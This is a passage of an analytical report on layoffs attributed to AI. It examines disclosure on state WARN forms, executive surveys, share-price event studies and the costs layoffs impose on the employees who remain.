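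If New York's employers had cited AI at the same rate as employers in Challenger's 2025 count, they would have ticked the box for AI on notices covering about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers. The actual count of zero is less surprising than this comparison suggests, because AI-attributed cuts come from a small number of companies. But Amazon, which mentioned AI in its October 2025 layoff letter, was one of the employers that filed notices.

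An employer can honestly describe a layoff differently on a form and in a press release, because the form concerns particular jobs at particular sites, while a press release can describe a strategy for the whole company. If the employer is cutting jobs in anticipation of AI or to fund data centres, it may also have no working technology to name.

The question on New York's WARN form is also unclear. In the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth explain that the state changed the form but not the law, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer, what "automation" covers, and whether AI must be the only cause. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*, call the checkbox mandatory, so employment lawyers differ on whether employers must answer.

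Executives also have more incentive to credit AI in front of investors than on a state form. Crediting AI may persuade investors that the company is efficient, while ticking a box for the state's labour department brings no such benefit and invites questions from unions, reporters and legislators. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance as an obstacle before the checkbox existed.

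The notices also leave out smaller layoffs. Apart from closures and some other special cases, New York requires a notice only if at least 250 full-time employees at a site lose their jobs within 30 days, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the site's staff. A company with 1,000 people in one office could lay off 200 of them without filing a notice.

The count of zero is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part in New York's layoffs. It more strongly suggests that employers will not volunteer AI as a cause when they gain nothing from doing so, and their statements to investors therefore deserve less confidence.

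### How over-reporting and under-reporting arise

Suppose AI caused a layoff if the company would not have made it without AI. Let N be all announced cuts and T the number that AI caused. Employers name AI for a share r of the cuts it caused and for a share f of the cuts it did not cause. Then:

AI-attributed cuts = r × T + f × (N − T)

From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 of 692,510 job cuts to AI. If they attributed 80% of the cuts that AI caused to AI, along with 15% of the rest, AI caused about 59,000 cuts. If those shares were 50% and 5%, it caused about 239,000. If employers attributed 20.6% of all cuts to AI regardless of cause, the count contains no information about how many AI caused, and the true number could even be zero. Nobody has measured either share, so the same published count is compatible with very different amounts of displacement. Both shares can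 also change over time, which makes the trend nearly as hard to interpret as the level.

Misattribution of job cuts to AI, the f in the formula, increases when AI sounds like a better explanation for layoffs than falling sales or past overhiring. It also increases when a company has several reasons for a layoff and leads with the most forward-looking one.

Employers can also leave AI out of the reasons they give for job cuts. They attributed 128,255 cuts in the first 11 months of 2025 to "restructuring", a category that could include reorganisations around AI because it doesn't specify why a company reorganised. Companies may also retract a link to AI once it attracts attention. In early 2024, UPS chief executive Carol Tomé said new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the delivery company's history. One of her examples was machine learning that let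 salespeople put together proposals without asking pricing experts. According to Fortune (2024), a spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly linked it to the layoffs.

Counts of job cuts attributed to AI miss some of its effects. A company can leave posts empty when people resign, as Klarna did, or end contracts with outside suppliers. A business that loses customers to a chatbot will probably blame any job cuts on weak demand. These omissions could be large, because not replacing people is cheaper than laying them off and attracts less attention. A count of announcements is therefore a fair record of how often employers publicly attribute job cuts to AI, but it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of jobs AI has eliminated.

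### Proposals for better reporting

Several governments want to require the explanations for job cuts that companies now give voluntarily. California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged. The state will also publish a quarterly summary. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* gives the start date as 1 January, while Giella gives July 2027. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 also addresses AI in layoff notices.

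New York's legislature has passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act, which was awaiting the governor's signature in August 2026. It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on their use of AI. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the reports would cover employees displaced, hours reduced, jobs created and posts left unfilled because of AI. The data on unfilled posts would fill one of the largest gaps in Challenger's figures, and including new jobs would show whether a company is reducing its staff or changing the mix.

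U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Congress has not passed the bill. Under it, companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and the department would publish the results.

All of these measures rely on employers to decide which job cuts AI caused. A legal duty may make them less likely to leave AI out, but a company that can't tell whether AI or overhiring led to its layoffs will have to guess. Regulators would learn more by asking for facts an auditor could check, such as which system took over the work, what share of it the system handled before the layoff, and how many of the jobs the company had refilled a year later.

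## What executives and managers report in surveys

Counts of announced layoffs miss companies that leave posts empty or cut staff quietly. Surveys can cover those companies by asking executives directly how AI has affected their workforce, but the results vary widely. In one survey, fewer than 10% of companies said AI had changed their headcount, while in another, 99% of chief executives expected it to reduce theirs within two years. Most of that gap comes from differences in who answered and what the researchers asked.

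### Nearly 6,000 companies in four countries

The strongest survey is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. The American and British organisers recruited participants by phone to confirm their job and employer, and did not pay them. Central banks backed the survey in every country except Australia, where a university ran it.

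More than 90% of the executives reported that adopting AI had not affected their number of employees over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as the volume of sales per employee. For each question, they chose from five answers ranging from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%. They also reported the effects they expected over the next three years.

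News reports often attribute the finding that about 90% of executives saw no productivity gain to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The finding comes from the same paper by Yotzov and colleagues, which the Atlanta Fed reissued in its own series in March. The Atlanta Fed also runs the American part of the survey. Yotzov and colleagues reported "over 80%" in an earlier abstract, so that figure isn't a separate result either.

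Executives expected much larger effects over the next three years. Sales per employee can rise because a company sells more or because it employs fewer people, so the executives' answers also show how they expect to use the gain. The last column is the expected fall in employment divided by the expected rise in sales per employee.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Sales per employee | Employment | Implied output | Share of the gain taken as fewer jobs |
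|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +2.25% | −1.19% | +1.06% | 53% |
| Britain | +1.86% | −1.36% | +0.50% | 73% |
| Germany | +0.87% | −0.06% | +0.81% | 7% |
| Australia | +0.92% | +0.05% | +0.96% | none |
| All four | +1.44% | −0.68% | +0.76% | 47% |

On average, American executives therefore expect to take about half of the gain as fewer jobs and half as more output, but individual companies differ. Across the four countries, 26% of companies expect AI to reduce their employment, 63% expect no effect, and the rest expect an increase. Yotzov and colleagues suggest that stricter labour laws may explain the small effects in Germany and Australia. If so, the cost of dismissing people influences how companies use AI, which is consistent with the earlier discussion of severance.

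The researchers also asked some of the British executives who expected lower employment how it would happen. These executives expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and a third from more people leaving. Counts of announced layoffs would therefore leave out most of it.

British companies that expected faster employment growth in 2025 also expected AI to eliminate fewer jobs. Each extra percentage point of expected growth went with an expected AI effect on employment that was about 0.05 points less negative. This is weak support for the theory that struggling companies use AI to cut staff and growing ones use it to expand, because a company that planned to cut jobs with AI would also have forecast slower employment growth.

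The survey's main weakness is how it measures large cuts. The researchers counted every answer of "more than 5%" as 7.5% when calculating averages, so a company like Block, which cut about 40% of its staff, would count as having cut 7.5%. If companies that employ 1% of all workers had cut 40% of their staff because of AI, the true average reduction would be about 0.3 percentage points larger than the survey's figure. That difference is more than three times the 0.09% reduction the survey found for the United States over the past three years. The survey is good evidence about what most companies have done, but it could understate severe cuts at a few.

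### What finance chiefs want from AI

Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond ran the other well-designed survey. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 734 American finance executives. Most belong to a long-running panel and answered in November and December 2025. The panel's response rate was 24%, or 45% among recently active members. The median company had 118 employees. An earlier version of the paper, which mentions "nearly 750" executives, describes the same survey.

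The executives reported how their company's use of AI had affected its total employment, revenue and output per worker over the past 12 months, and what effects they expected over the next 12. The average reported effect on employment in 2025 was close to zero. For 2026, companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7%, while smaller ones expected a slight increase. After adjusting the sample to resemble the American economy, Baslandze and colleagues estimate that AI will eliminate about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the workforce. The margin of error puts the loss between about 262,000 and 741,000 jobs. Three-quarters of the losses would be in finance and in services that employ many graduates.

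The survey figure is several times the number of cuts that employers attributed to AI in Challenger's count for the first 11 months of 2026. Both figures could be right, since only the survey includes jobs that companies never refill. But the survey figure is a forecast, and executives may have changed their plans.

When the researchers asked the executives to describe in their own words which roles AI had replaced or would replace, half said none, 44% named some, and 6% were unsure. Clerical work was the most common answer. Executives expected clerical jobs to fall by more than 2 percentage points as a share of their workforce by 2028, mainly at large companies. They also expected to employ more engineers and data analysts, mainly at small companies. A laid-off clerk may therefore need to change employer as well as occupation.

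The survey also covers companies' motives for spending on AI. The *Internet Appendix* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gives the average importance of each motive on a scale from 0 to 4. Improving production efficiency scored 2.9, improving labour productivity 2.7, and reducing labour costs 2.0, which means "moderately important". Executives may play down that last motive because it sounds harsh, although they have less reason to do so in a confidential survey than in a press release.

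Baslandze and colleagues compared companies in the same broad sector and found that their motives matched their plans. Companies that rated lower labour costs as very or extremely important expected AI to reduce their employment in 2026 by about 1 percentage point more than other companies did. They did not expect AI to bring in more revenue. Companies that gave the same rating to developing products expected about 1.2 percentage points more revenue growth from AI, with no clear effect on employment. These comparisons suggest that AI's effects depend on what managers want from it. They do not show why some managers want lower costs, and the survey had no questions about share prices, debt or pressure from investors.

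Executives also seem to overestimate what they have gained so far. On average, they said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but the changes they reported in revenue and employment imply a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference mostly reflects a delay before better work turns into revenue, as in the J-curve. John Graham, who directs the survey, told Fortune (2026) that the gains executives see today are more wishful than real.

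Another, simpler explanation is that executives may notice faster work even at companies that, as described earlier, make no use of the time saved. A finance chief at such a company has paid for an AI tool but has no financial return to show investors, and cutting staff is the quickest way to turn the saved time into profit.

### Cuts made in anticipation

Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan published the best-known figures on anticipatory layoffs in the Harvard Business Review in January 2026. In *The six-stage journey*, Srinivasan describes the sample as 1,006 top executives in 32 industries and 11 countries. The same survey appears in the Return on AI Institute's March press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), and is almost certainly the source of the 60% and 2% figures that Rumage cites.

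The release also reports that 2% of organisations made large cuts based on working AI, but says "nearly 90%" had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) gives "almost 60%" for what seems to be the same result. The "thirty times" in the release's title helps explain the difference, since thirty times 2% is 60%. Most likely, about 60% had cut headcount in anticipation of AI, and about another 30% had only slowed or frozen hiring.

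The comparison in the title is unfair, however, because the 60% apparently includes cuts of any size, while the 2% includes only large ones. A company that had already replaced a few people with a working AI system would be in neither group. The survey supports the claim that anticipatory cuts are more common than large cuts based on working AI, but it doesn't show that they are thirty times as common as all cuts based on working AI.

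The 90% figure also conflicts with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, and the difference in wording only partly explains the conflict. An executive who froze hiring because of what AI might do later could still honestly say that adopting AI had not affected employment so far. But that executive should expect AI to reduce employment in the next three years, and only 26% of companies in the four-country survey did. Davenport and Srinivasan probably surveyed companies larger or much keener on AI. In their survey, 90% of organisations said they were getting value from AI.

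Most of the organisations had changed their staffing because of AI, but 58% had not trained employees in basic AI tools, which fits the idea that companies are taking the savings before making the investment. According to the Return on AI Institute, organisations that trained both employees and leaders were 23 percentage points more likely to get high value from AI. But the institute's partner, Scaled Agile, issued the release and sells AI training, and successful companies may have more money for courses.

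### What companies do with the gains

EY, an accounting and consulting firm, asked more directly how companies use their gains from AI, and 17% reported cutting staff. This is fairly close to the 23% of senior managers in Gartner's 2026 survey who said AI had reduced their headcount. The other 83% in EY's survey did not necessarily use the gains to grow. Some may have left posts empty without counting that as a cut, and others may not have put the saved time to any particular use.

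Fortune (2025) reported in October that Goldman Sachs had asked its bankers about their corporate clients. The bankers said 11% of clients overall, and 31% of technology, media and communications companies, were linking layoffs to AI. Of the bankers, 47% said their clients mainly used AI to raise productivity and revenue, and about a fifth said clients mainly used it to cut costs. The bankers know these companies' finances well, but they are passing on what clients tell them, and clients who want to raise money have good reason to emphasise growth.

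McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, has the most recent figure on financial results. Only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and the share had not risen. A company that had used AI to cut much of its payroll without losing output should have noticed an effect on profit, although small savings could go unnoticed and new AI costs could cancel larger ones. Still, most companies probably have not made large savings with AI, even though AI agents improved greatly over the year.

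### Why the answers range from under 10% to 99%

The table below lists results from six surveys, ordered by the share of respondents who linked AI to changes in their workforce. The 80% figure comes from a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue (Angelo, 2026). The 99% figure comes from a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*.

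| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | AI has raised or lowered employment in the past three years | under 10% |
| EY | Gains from AI led to staff cuts | 17% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | AI will lower employment in the next three years | 26% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | AI has replaced or will replace some roles | 44% |
| Davenport and Srinivasan | Cut headcount in anticipation of AI | about 60% |
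| Gartner, large companies | Workforce reductions | 80% |
| Mercer, chief executives | At least some AI-driven reduction within two years | 99% |

Large companies are much more likely than small ones to report "some" or "any" job reductions, even when AI eliminates the same share of jobs at each. Suppose AI eliminates one job in every thousand, at random. A company with 50 workers has about a 5% chance of losing at least one job, a company with 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a company with 10,000 is almost certain to lose at least one. If the chief executives Mercer surveyed run large companies, nearly all of them could truthfully expect some reduction even if AI eliminated only 0.1% of their jobs.

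Large companies also seem to expect deeper cuts, as well as a greater chance of any cut. In an S&P Global survey, the share of large companies that expected AI to reduce their employment in 2026 was 13 points higher than the share that expected an increase. Among small and medium companies, the share that expected an increase was higher, by 3 and 2 points respectively. Yotzov and colleagues found that a British company with ten times as many employees as another expected AI to reduce its employment by nearly half a percentage point more. Large companies may expect more cuts because they have more people doing the same routine task, so automating it saves more, and because they are more likely to have shareholders who expect a return on AI spending. Neither survey separates these explanations.

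Executives predict larger staff cuts from AI than they report having made. Vanessa Parli of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI told CIO Dive that companies have tended to cut headcount by less than they expected. This is a reason to discount the forecasts, but executives' expectations have been growing. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.4%. They gave the later forecast before most of the improvement in AI agents during 2026, so this time it could be too low.

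Respondents also have different reasons to credit AI or not mention it, depending on the survey. Executives gain nothing by exaggerating what AI has done in a central bank's confidential survey, but in a survey about getting value from AI, they may want to seem advanced and may remember an ordinary hiring freeze as part of an AI strategy. This could help explain why 90% of organisations report value from AI in one survey while only 37% report any effect on profit in another.

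Even candid executives can be wrong. Those in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and they may not know how much work it does further down the company. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their companies by about 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected a fall of 1.2%. Executives know more about hiring plans, so the employees are probably too optimistic. If so, many employees will be surprised by cuts their managers already have in mind.

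### Do managers admit to AI-washing?

Managers seem to admit to AI-washing in only one of these surveys, the Resume.org poll cited earlier. In that poll, 59% of 1,000 hiring managers said they emphasise AI because it is better received than financial trouble.

Even if every answer is honest, the responses would not show that AI was a false reason, because a company can have two real reasons for a layoff and emphasise the more attractive one. The statement also combines what companies say with why they say it, so a manager who emphasises AI because it was the main cause has no good way to agree with only the first part. Hiring managers often have no part in writing layoff announcements, so some may have been guessing at their employer's motives.

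Some respondents may also not have been hiring managers. Resume.org used an online panel, where people typically describe their own jobs and receive a reward for answering. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents to paid online surveys aimed at a particular group did not belong to it. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but even a much smaller share would matter. If 20% of the respondents were not hiring managers, the figure for actual hiring managers could be anywhere from 49% to 74%, depending on how the others answered. If 80% were not, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A larger sample would not fix this, because the margin of error pollsters usually quote assumes respondents are who they say they are.

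The poll fits other signs that companies choose their explanations to suit the audience, such as the empty boxes on New York's layoff notices, but it cannot be used to estimate how many companies do this. A better survey would verify each respondent's job and include separate questions about what caused the layoff, what the company said publicly, and who chose the wording.

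## Share prices and company performance after AI-attributed layoffs

The available averages suggest that shares have barely moved, or have fallen, after AI-attributed layoffs. Yet managers who emphasise AI when they announce layoffs assume that investors will welcome this. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, wrote in a January report quoted by Sherwood News that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past overhiring. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) repeats the common claim that such announcements often lift share prices, but does not test it. Meta's recovery in 2023 makes the belief understandable.

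### How to measure the market's reaction

A share can rise on the day of a layoff simply because the whole market rose. Researchers deal with this by using an event study, which compares the share's actual return on the day with the return they would have expected from the market's movement:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its average daily return when the market does not move. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period so that the event cannot affect them. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026), for example, uses the 120 trading days ending ten days before the period under study. A simpler version subtracts the market's return from the share's.

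Suppose a company announces a layoff before the market opens, and that its α is 0 and its β is 1.2.

| | Day of the announcement | Next day | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share's return | +2.0% | −1.0% | +1.0% |
| Market's return | +2.0% | −0.5% | +1.5% |
| Expected return (1.2 × market) | +2.4% | −0.6% | +1.8% |
| **Abnormal return** | **−0.4%** | **−0.4%** | **−0.8%** |

A newspaper could truthfully report that the shares rose 2% on news of the layoff, although they did slightly worse than expected on both days. Shares can also fall while doing better than expected. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) reports that Broadcom's shares fell 1.3% on the day another chipmaker, Microchip, announced a takeover of Microsemi. The market fell about 1.7%, so Broadcom's abnormal return was +0.4%.

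*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) assigns company news published after the market closes to the following trading day, because investors can't react to it in normal trading until then.

The abnormal return after a single layoff is weak evidence of how investors reacted to it. If a share price typically moves 2% a day for other reasons, a 1% reaction to the layoff cannot be distinguished from ordinary movement. Averaging the returns from 100 unrelated layoffs reduces the standard error to 0.2%, so an average gain of 1% should be easy to detect.

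### Average reactions, and Block's jump

According to *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025), in the past a company's shares tended to rise when it presented layoffs as a strategic restructuring and to fall when it blamed them on weak sales or rising costs.

Goldman Sachs found that this had changed by late 2025. Most of the recent increase in layoff announcements came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as a restructuring driven by automation, yet their shares fell by an average of 2%. Goldman's analysts think investors did not believe these reasons. Compared with others in their industries, the companies that announced layoffs had faster growth in capital expenditure, debt and interest costs, and slower profit growth. This is some of the better evidence that cost pressure is behind layoffs that companies attribute to technology, although it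 covers automation and restructuring in general as well as AI.

Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American listed companies over five years (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*). The average return after AI-attributed layoffs was close to zero. Their earlier work found that announcing an AI investment did not consistently raise a company's share price either.

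Ma adds that the reaction was negative or close to zero for more than half of the layoffs. This would be expected even if AI-attributed layoffs had no effect on share prices, because about half of the reactions would be negative by chance and some of the rest would be close to zero. The article gives neither the exact average reaction nor its margin of error, so it is hard to say how large an average gain can be ruled out.

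Announcements of AI investment and of AI-attributed layoffs also both became more frequent over those five years. Ma thinks this reflects a strategy of cutting payroll to show a quick return on AI spending. Some companies in the study laid people off first to free money for AI. Ma's explanation is plausible, but companies talked more about AI in every context during that period, so both kinds of announcement would probably have increased anyway. Evidence that companies that invested heavily in AI were later more likely to make such layoffs than similar companies that invested less would be more convincing.

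Block is Ma's example of a company whose shares jumped on news of AI-attributed layoffs. The case was unusual because the cut was far larger than press reports had suggested. It was also large enough to change the company's value. The expected payroll saving of $800 million to $900 million a year comes to about $670 million after tax at 21%. At a discount rate of 10%, that saving would be worth $6.7 billion if it lasted forever and $2.5 billion if it lasted five years.

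Investors could therefore have bid up the shares because they wanted a smaller payroll, even if they didn't accept Dorsey's argument that small teams with AI can do more. Block also announced the cut in its quarterly letter to shareholders, so the jump partly reflects whatever else investors learned that day. A 5% cut that investors already expected would probably not raise a company's share price as much.

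### CNBC's count of 23 companies

The most widely repeated figure on share prices comes from CNBC, which tracked 23 large American companies in the S&P 500 index that had linked layoffs to AI. *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (Market Briefs, 2026) reports that 13 of them, or about 56%, were trading below their announcement-day price on 15 May 2026. Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average.

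The 25% average fall covers only the 13 companies whose shares had fallen. If shares in the other ten had risen by an average of 32.5%, the average change for all 23 would have been zero.

Thirteen falls among 23 shares is also close to what chance would produce. If each share were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 13 would fall about a third of the time. Market Briefs notes that the wider market had been reaching record highs, which makes the falls a little more surprising. But even if only 40% of comparable shares had fallen over the same periods, there would be an 8% chance that 13 or more of the 23 would fall.

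The count's main weakness is that it compares each company only with its own past. Salesforce's shares had fallen about 32% since September 2025, when the company said AI agents had replaced support staff. But software shares in general also fell in early 2026 because investors feared AI would damage the industry (Fortune, 2026). If shares in similar software companies had fallen 30%, only about two percentage points of Salesforce's fall would be left to explain, and the layoff would be just one possible cause.

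Nike's shares had dropped about 35% since January, when it cut nearly 800 distribution jobs and cited automation. Nike employs tens of thousands of people, so a cut of that size can hardly explain the drop. Market Briefs mentions tariffs and the costs of the Iran war as other pressures on these companies. It also cites a 54% fall at Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, but Fiverr isn't in the S&P 500.

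Even with a proper comparison, it would be hard to isolate a layoff's effect over such long periods, because a share that moves 2% a day for unrelated reasons will typically drift about 26% in either direction over eight months. The count refutes the idea that crediting AI for a layoff reliably leads to a higher share price, but it can't show that the layoffs made share prices fall.

### What a near-zero reaction can mean

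Ma interprets the muted reaction to AI-attributed layoffs as a sign of hidden costs that cancel out the savings. The reaction could also mean that investors had foreseen the cuts. If a company is worth $100 million without a layoff and $105 million with one, its share price before the announcement depends on how likely investors think the layoff is.

| Chance investors give the layoff | Value before the announcement, $ million | Reaction if the company cuts | Reaction if it says it will not cut |
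|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0 | +5.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 102.5 | +2.4% | −2.4% |
| 80% | 104.0 | +1.0% | −3.8% |
| 100% | 105.0 | 0% | −4.8% |

When investors are sure a company will lay off staff, its value doesn't rise when it announces the layoff, but it loses almost 5% of its value if it decides against it. In every row, the company is worth $5 million more if it cuts staff. An event study of layoffs includes only companies that went ahead, so it leaves out the losses at those that did not. Executives who feel that the market is pushing them to cut staff could therefore be right even if the average reaction to layoffs is zero. Similarly, managers in Stein's model sacrifice long-term value even though investors are not fooled on average.

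A small share-price reaction doesn't prove that investors expected the news, though. *Shadow Trading Targets* attributes the small movements in other chipmakers' shares on the day of the Microsemi takeover to investors having expected the deal, but the shares would have moved just as little if the deal didn't matter to those companies.

A layoff can also reveal bad news. If the payroll savings are worth 3% of the company's value, but investors conclude that sales must be weaker than they thought and lower their valuation by 3%, the share price does not move. Goldman's findings on debt and profits suggest that this happens. Competition could also keep the share price from rising. According to Market Briefs, Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School pointed out that the gain disappears if every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs. Customers would then get the savings through lower prices,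 and shareholders would get little.

Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart. If investors foresaw the layoffs, the companies' shares should have beaten the market in the preceding weeks, as rumours spread. If the layoffs revealed bad news, analysts should have lowered their sales forecasts afterwards. If the layoffs had hidden costs, profits should later disappoint. Ma's article describes no such tests, so the near-zero average is much stronger evidence that investors don't generally reward companies for announcing AI-attributed layoffs than that the layoffs were mistakes.

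Some executives probably cut staff expecting a rise in share price that never comes. The layoffs at Meta and Block are famous because the companies' shares rose, and few people remember the many announcements after which share prices barely moved. An executive who expects to do as well as Meta has also overlooked how much Meta had overhired and how far its shares had already fallen.

### Does employees' distrust of AI lower productivity?

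Ma and colleagues looked for hidden costs in what employees write about AI. Their data cover more than 3,200 companies, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*. They picked out comments on AI from millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where people anonymously rate their employers, and analysed how managers discussed AI in about 10,000 transcripts of investor calls.

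Employees' comments on AI were much more negative than their reviews as a whole, and the most negative were about job security. Their views of AI worsened sharply after their company announced AI-attributed layoffs. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were also more productive. Managers were consistently optimistic, but their optimism was not significantly related to productivity.

Ma concludes that AI-attributed layoffs are self-defeating because frightened employees resist the tools meant to make them more efficient. This is believable, since few people will enthusiastically teach an AI system to do their job if they think they will be dismissed once it can.

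The association between employees' views and productivity doesn't show that one causes the other. If a company buys an AI tool that works badly, its staff will complain and its productivity will suffer, even if nobody fears for their job. The reviews suggest this, since employees also complained about poor training and weak leadership on AI, and doubted that AI helped at all. A well-run company may also have both good tools and contented staff.

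The result for managers is even harder to interpret. If nearly all of them sound pleased with AI, their tone can't distinguish productive companies from unproductive ones, even if their beliefs matter.

The fall in employees' opinion of AI after a layoff is stronger evidence, because it follows the same companies over time. Part of the fall could still reflect a general trend, since opinion of AI has been getting worse nearly everywhere. HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* describes a Glassdoor analysis in which 81% of AI-related reviews were positive in 2019 and only 43% in 2026. Companies that laid people off need to be compared with similar ones that did not, or this trend will look like an effect of layoffs. However, the trend would not easily explain a sudden drop in the weeks after an announcement.

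Layoffs also change who writes reviews. Glassdoor's economist Chris Martin found in *Layoffs Cast a Long Shadow* (2025) that former employees wrote 26% of reviews before a layoff and 33% afterwards. Keum and Wang found in *Positional Technology* (2026) that senior employees wrote about AI more positively than junior ones in the same company, year and occupation. The average opinion in reviews could therefore fall after a layoff because more of them come from junior or former employees, even if no one has changed their mind.

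Keum and Wang's work helps explain why executives might underestimate the problem, though they do not claim to have shown cause either. Senior staff associate AI with strategy and productivity, while junior staff associate it with their skills and careers. Keum and Wang cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 76% of executives thought their employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of employees said they were.

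AI-attributed layoffs probably make the remaining staff warier of AI, but nobody has yet shown how much this reduces their output. A good test would compare AI use and output across teams at one company that have the same AI tool, where some teams had lost colleagues in an AI-attributed layoff and others had not.

### Returns on AI

Gartner (2026) surveyed large companies that were at least piloting AI agents or other automation, and 80% reported workforce reductions. The rate of reductions was nearly the same among companies with high returns on AI as among those with modest or negative returns, which suggests that cutting staff is not the main way to profit from AI. Gartner's analyst Helen Poitevin concluded that staff cuts "may create budget room, but they do not create return".

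The comparison is crude because it treats a company that cut 1% of its staff the same as one that cut 30%. As Angelo notes, many of these companies reduced their workforce regardless of AI, and an unrelated layoff is unlikely to affect the return on an AI project. The executives also judged their own returns, in the third quarter of 2025, when AI agents were far weaker than they are now. Equal rates suggest that layoffs are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good return, but they do not show that layoffs reduce returns or that investing in staff, as Gartner recommends, would produce better ones.

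Gartner's *Why Your Headcount Strategy Matters More Than AI Downsizing*, which advises executives, offers a possible reason for the weak link. It estimates that AI tools that help people with their existing work reduce headcount by only 0% to 3%. Redesigning a whole process can reduce it by up to 10%, and a highly automated contact centre may reduce it by 50%. Salesforce's 44% reduction in support staff is within the contact-centre estimate, but Block's cut of roughly 40% across the whole company is far more than Gartner would expect from better tools alone.

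Gartner also writes that many executives face a "board-level mandate" to reduce headcount. If a board demands a 10% cut and the company's AI tools make only 3% of the staff unnecessary, the company must find the other 7% by cutting surplus staff, dropping some work or giving the remaining employees more to do. It could still attribute the whole cut to AI.

### What layoffs do to the staff who remain

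Martin's study has the best data on the aftermath of layoffs. It covers 304 layoffs of at least 250 people at 197 companies between March 2021 and April 2025. These include layoffs of every kind, and most took place before companies commonly cited AI as a reason.

In the six months after a layoff, current employees rated their employer 0.16 stars lower out of five, and the share who approved of the chief executive fell 11 percentage points, from 73%. Ratings had not fully recovered after two years, and at the second year's pace recovery would have taken 32 months. Employers with the best ratings before the layoff lost 0.22 stars, while the worst-rated lost almost nothing. A repeat layoff did about twice as much damage in its first few months as an initial one, which supports Dorsey's preference for a single large cut.

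Martin accepts that ratings might have fallen even without the layoffs, since companies in trouble are more likely to lay people off. The analysis adjusts for each company's share price, which should remove some of this effect.

The evidence on resignations is less direct. In the year after a layoff, 40% more current employees started job applications on Glassdoor soon after writing a review. The increase came from more employees writing reviews, as each reviewer was about as likely to apply for a job as before. Martin assumes that resignations also rose by 40%, but did not observe them. Other research that Martin cites estimates that laying off just 1% of staff raises voluntary departures by 31%, which makes the assumption somewhat more plausible. The extra applicants were disproportionately people paid well above the usual rate for their job, whom a company would presumably most like to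 keep.

Martin turns these results into a cost for the first year:

- **Resignations:** if 13.5% of staff normally leave each year, a 40% increase means another 5.4%. Replacing each of them costs about 75% of a year's salary, or 4.1% of the remaining payroll in total.
- **Disengagement:** the share of current employees who gave one or two stars rose by 3.6 percentage points. If each such employee costs the company 34% of their salary in lost work, that adds 1.2%.

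The total is 5.3% of the remaining payroll. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers who each cost $100,000, a company that lays off 200 people saves $20 million a year in pay but loses about $4.2 million of it this way in the first year. A company that lays off 50 people saves $5 million and loses about $5.0 million, so it gains nothing in the first year, even before severance.

This assumes that a small layoff unsettles people as much as a large one, which is doubtful. The result also depends heavily on the guess about resignations. If resignations rose by 20% instead of 40%, the cost would be 3.2% of payroll, and a layoff of 50 people would save about $2 million after these costs. The savings also continue after the first year, while the disruption should fade. Hidden costs of this size could easily make a small layoff pointless for a company that wants quick results, but they would be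 far smaller than the savings from a cut like Block's.

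## What employment and hiring data show

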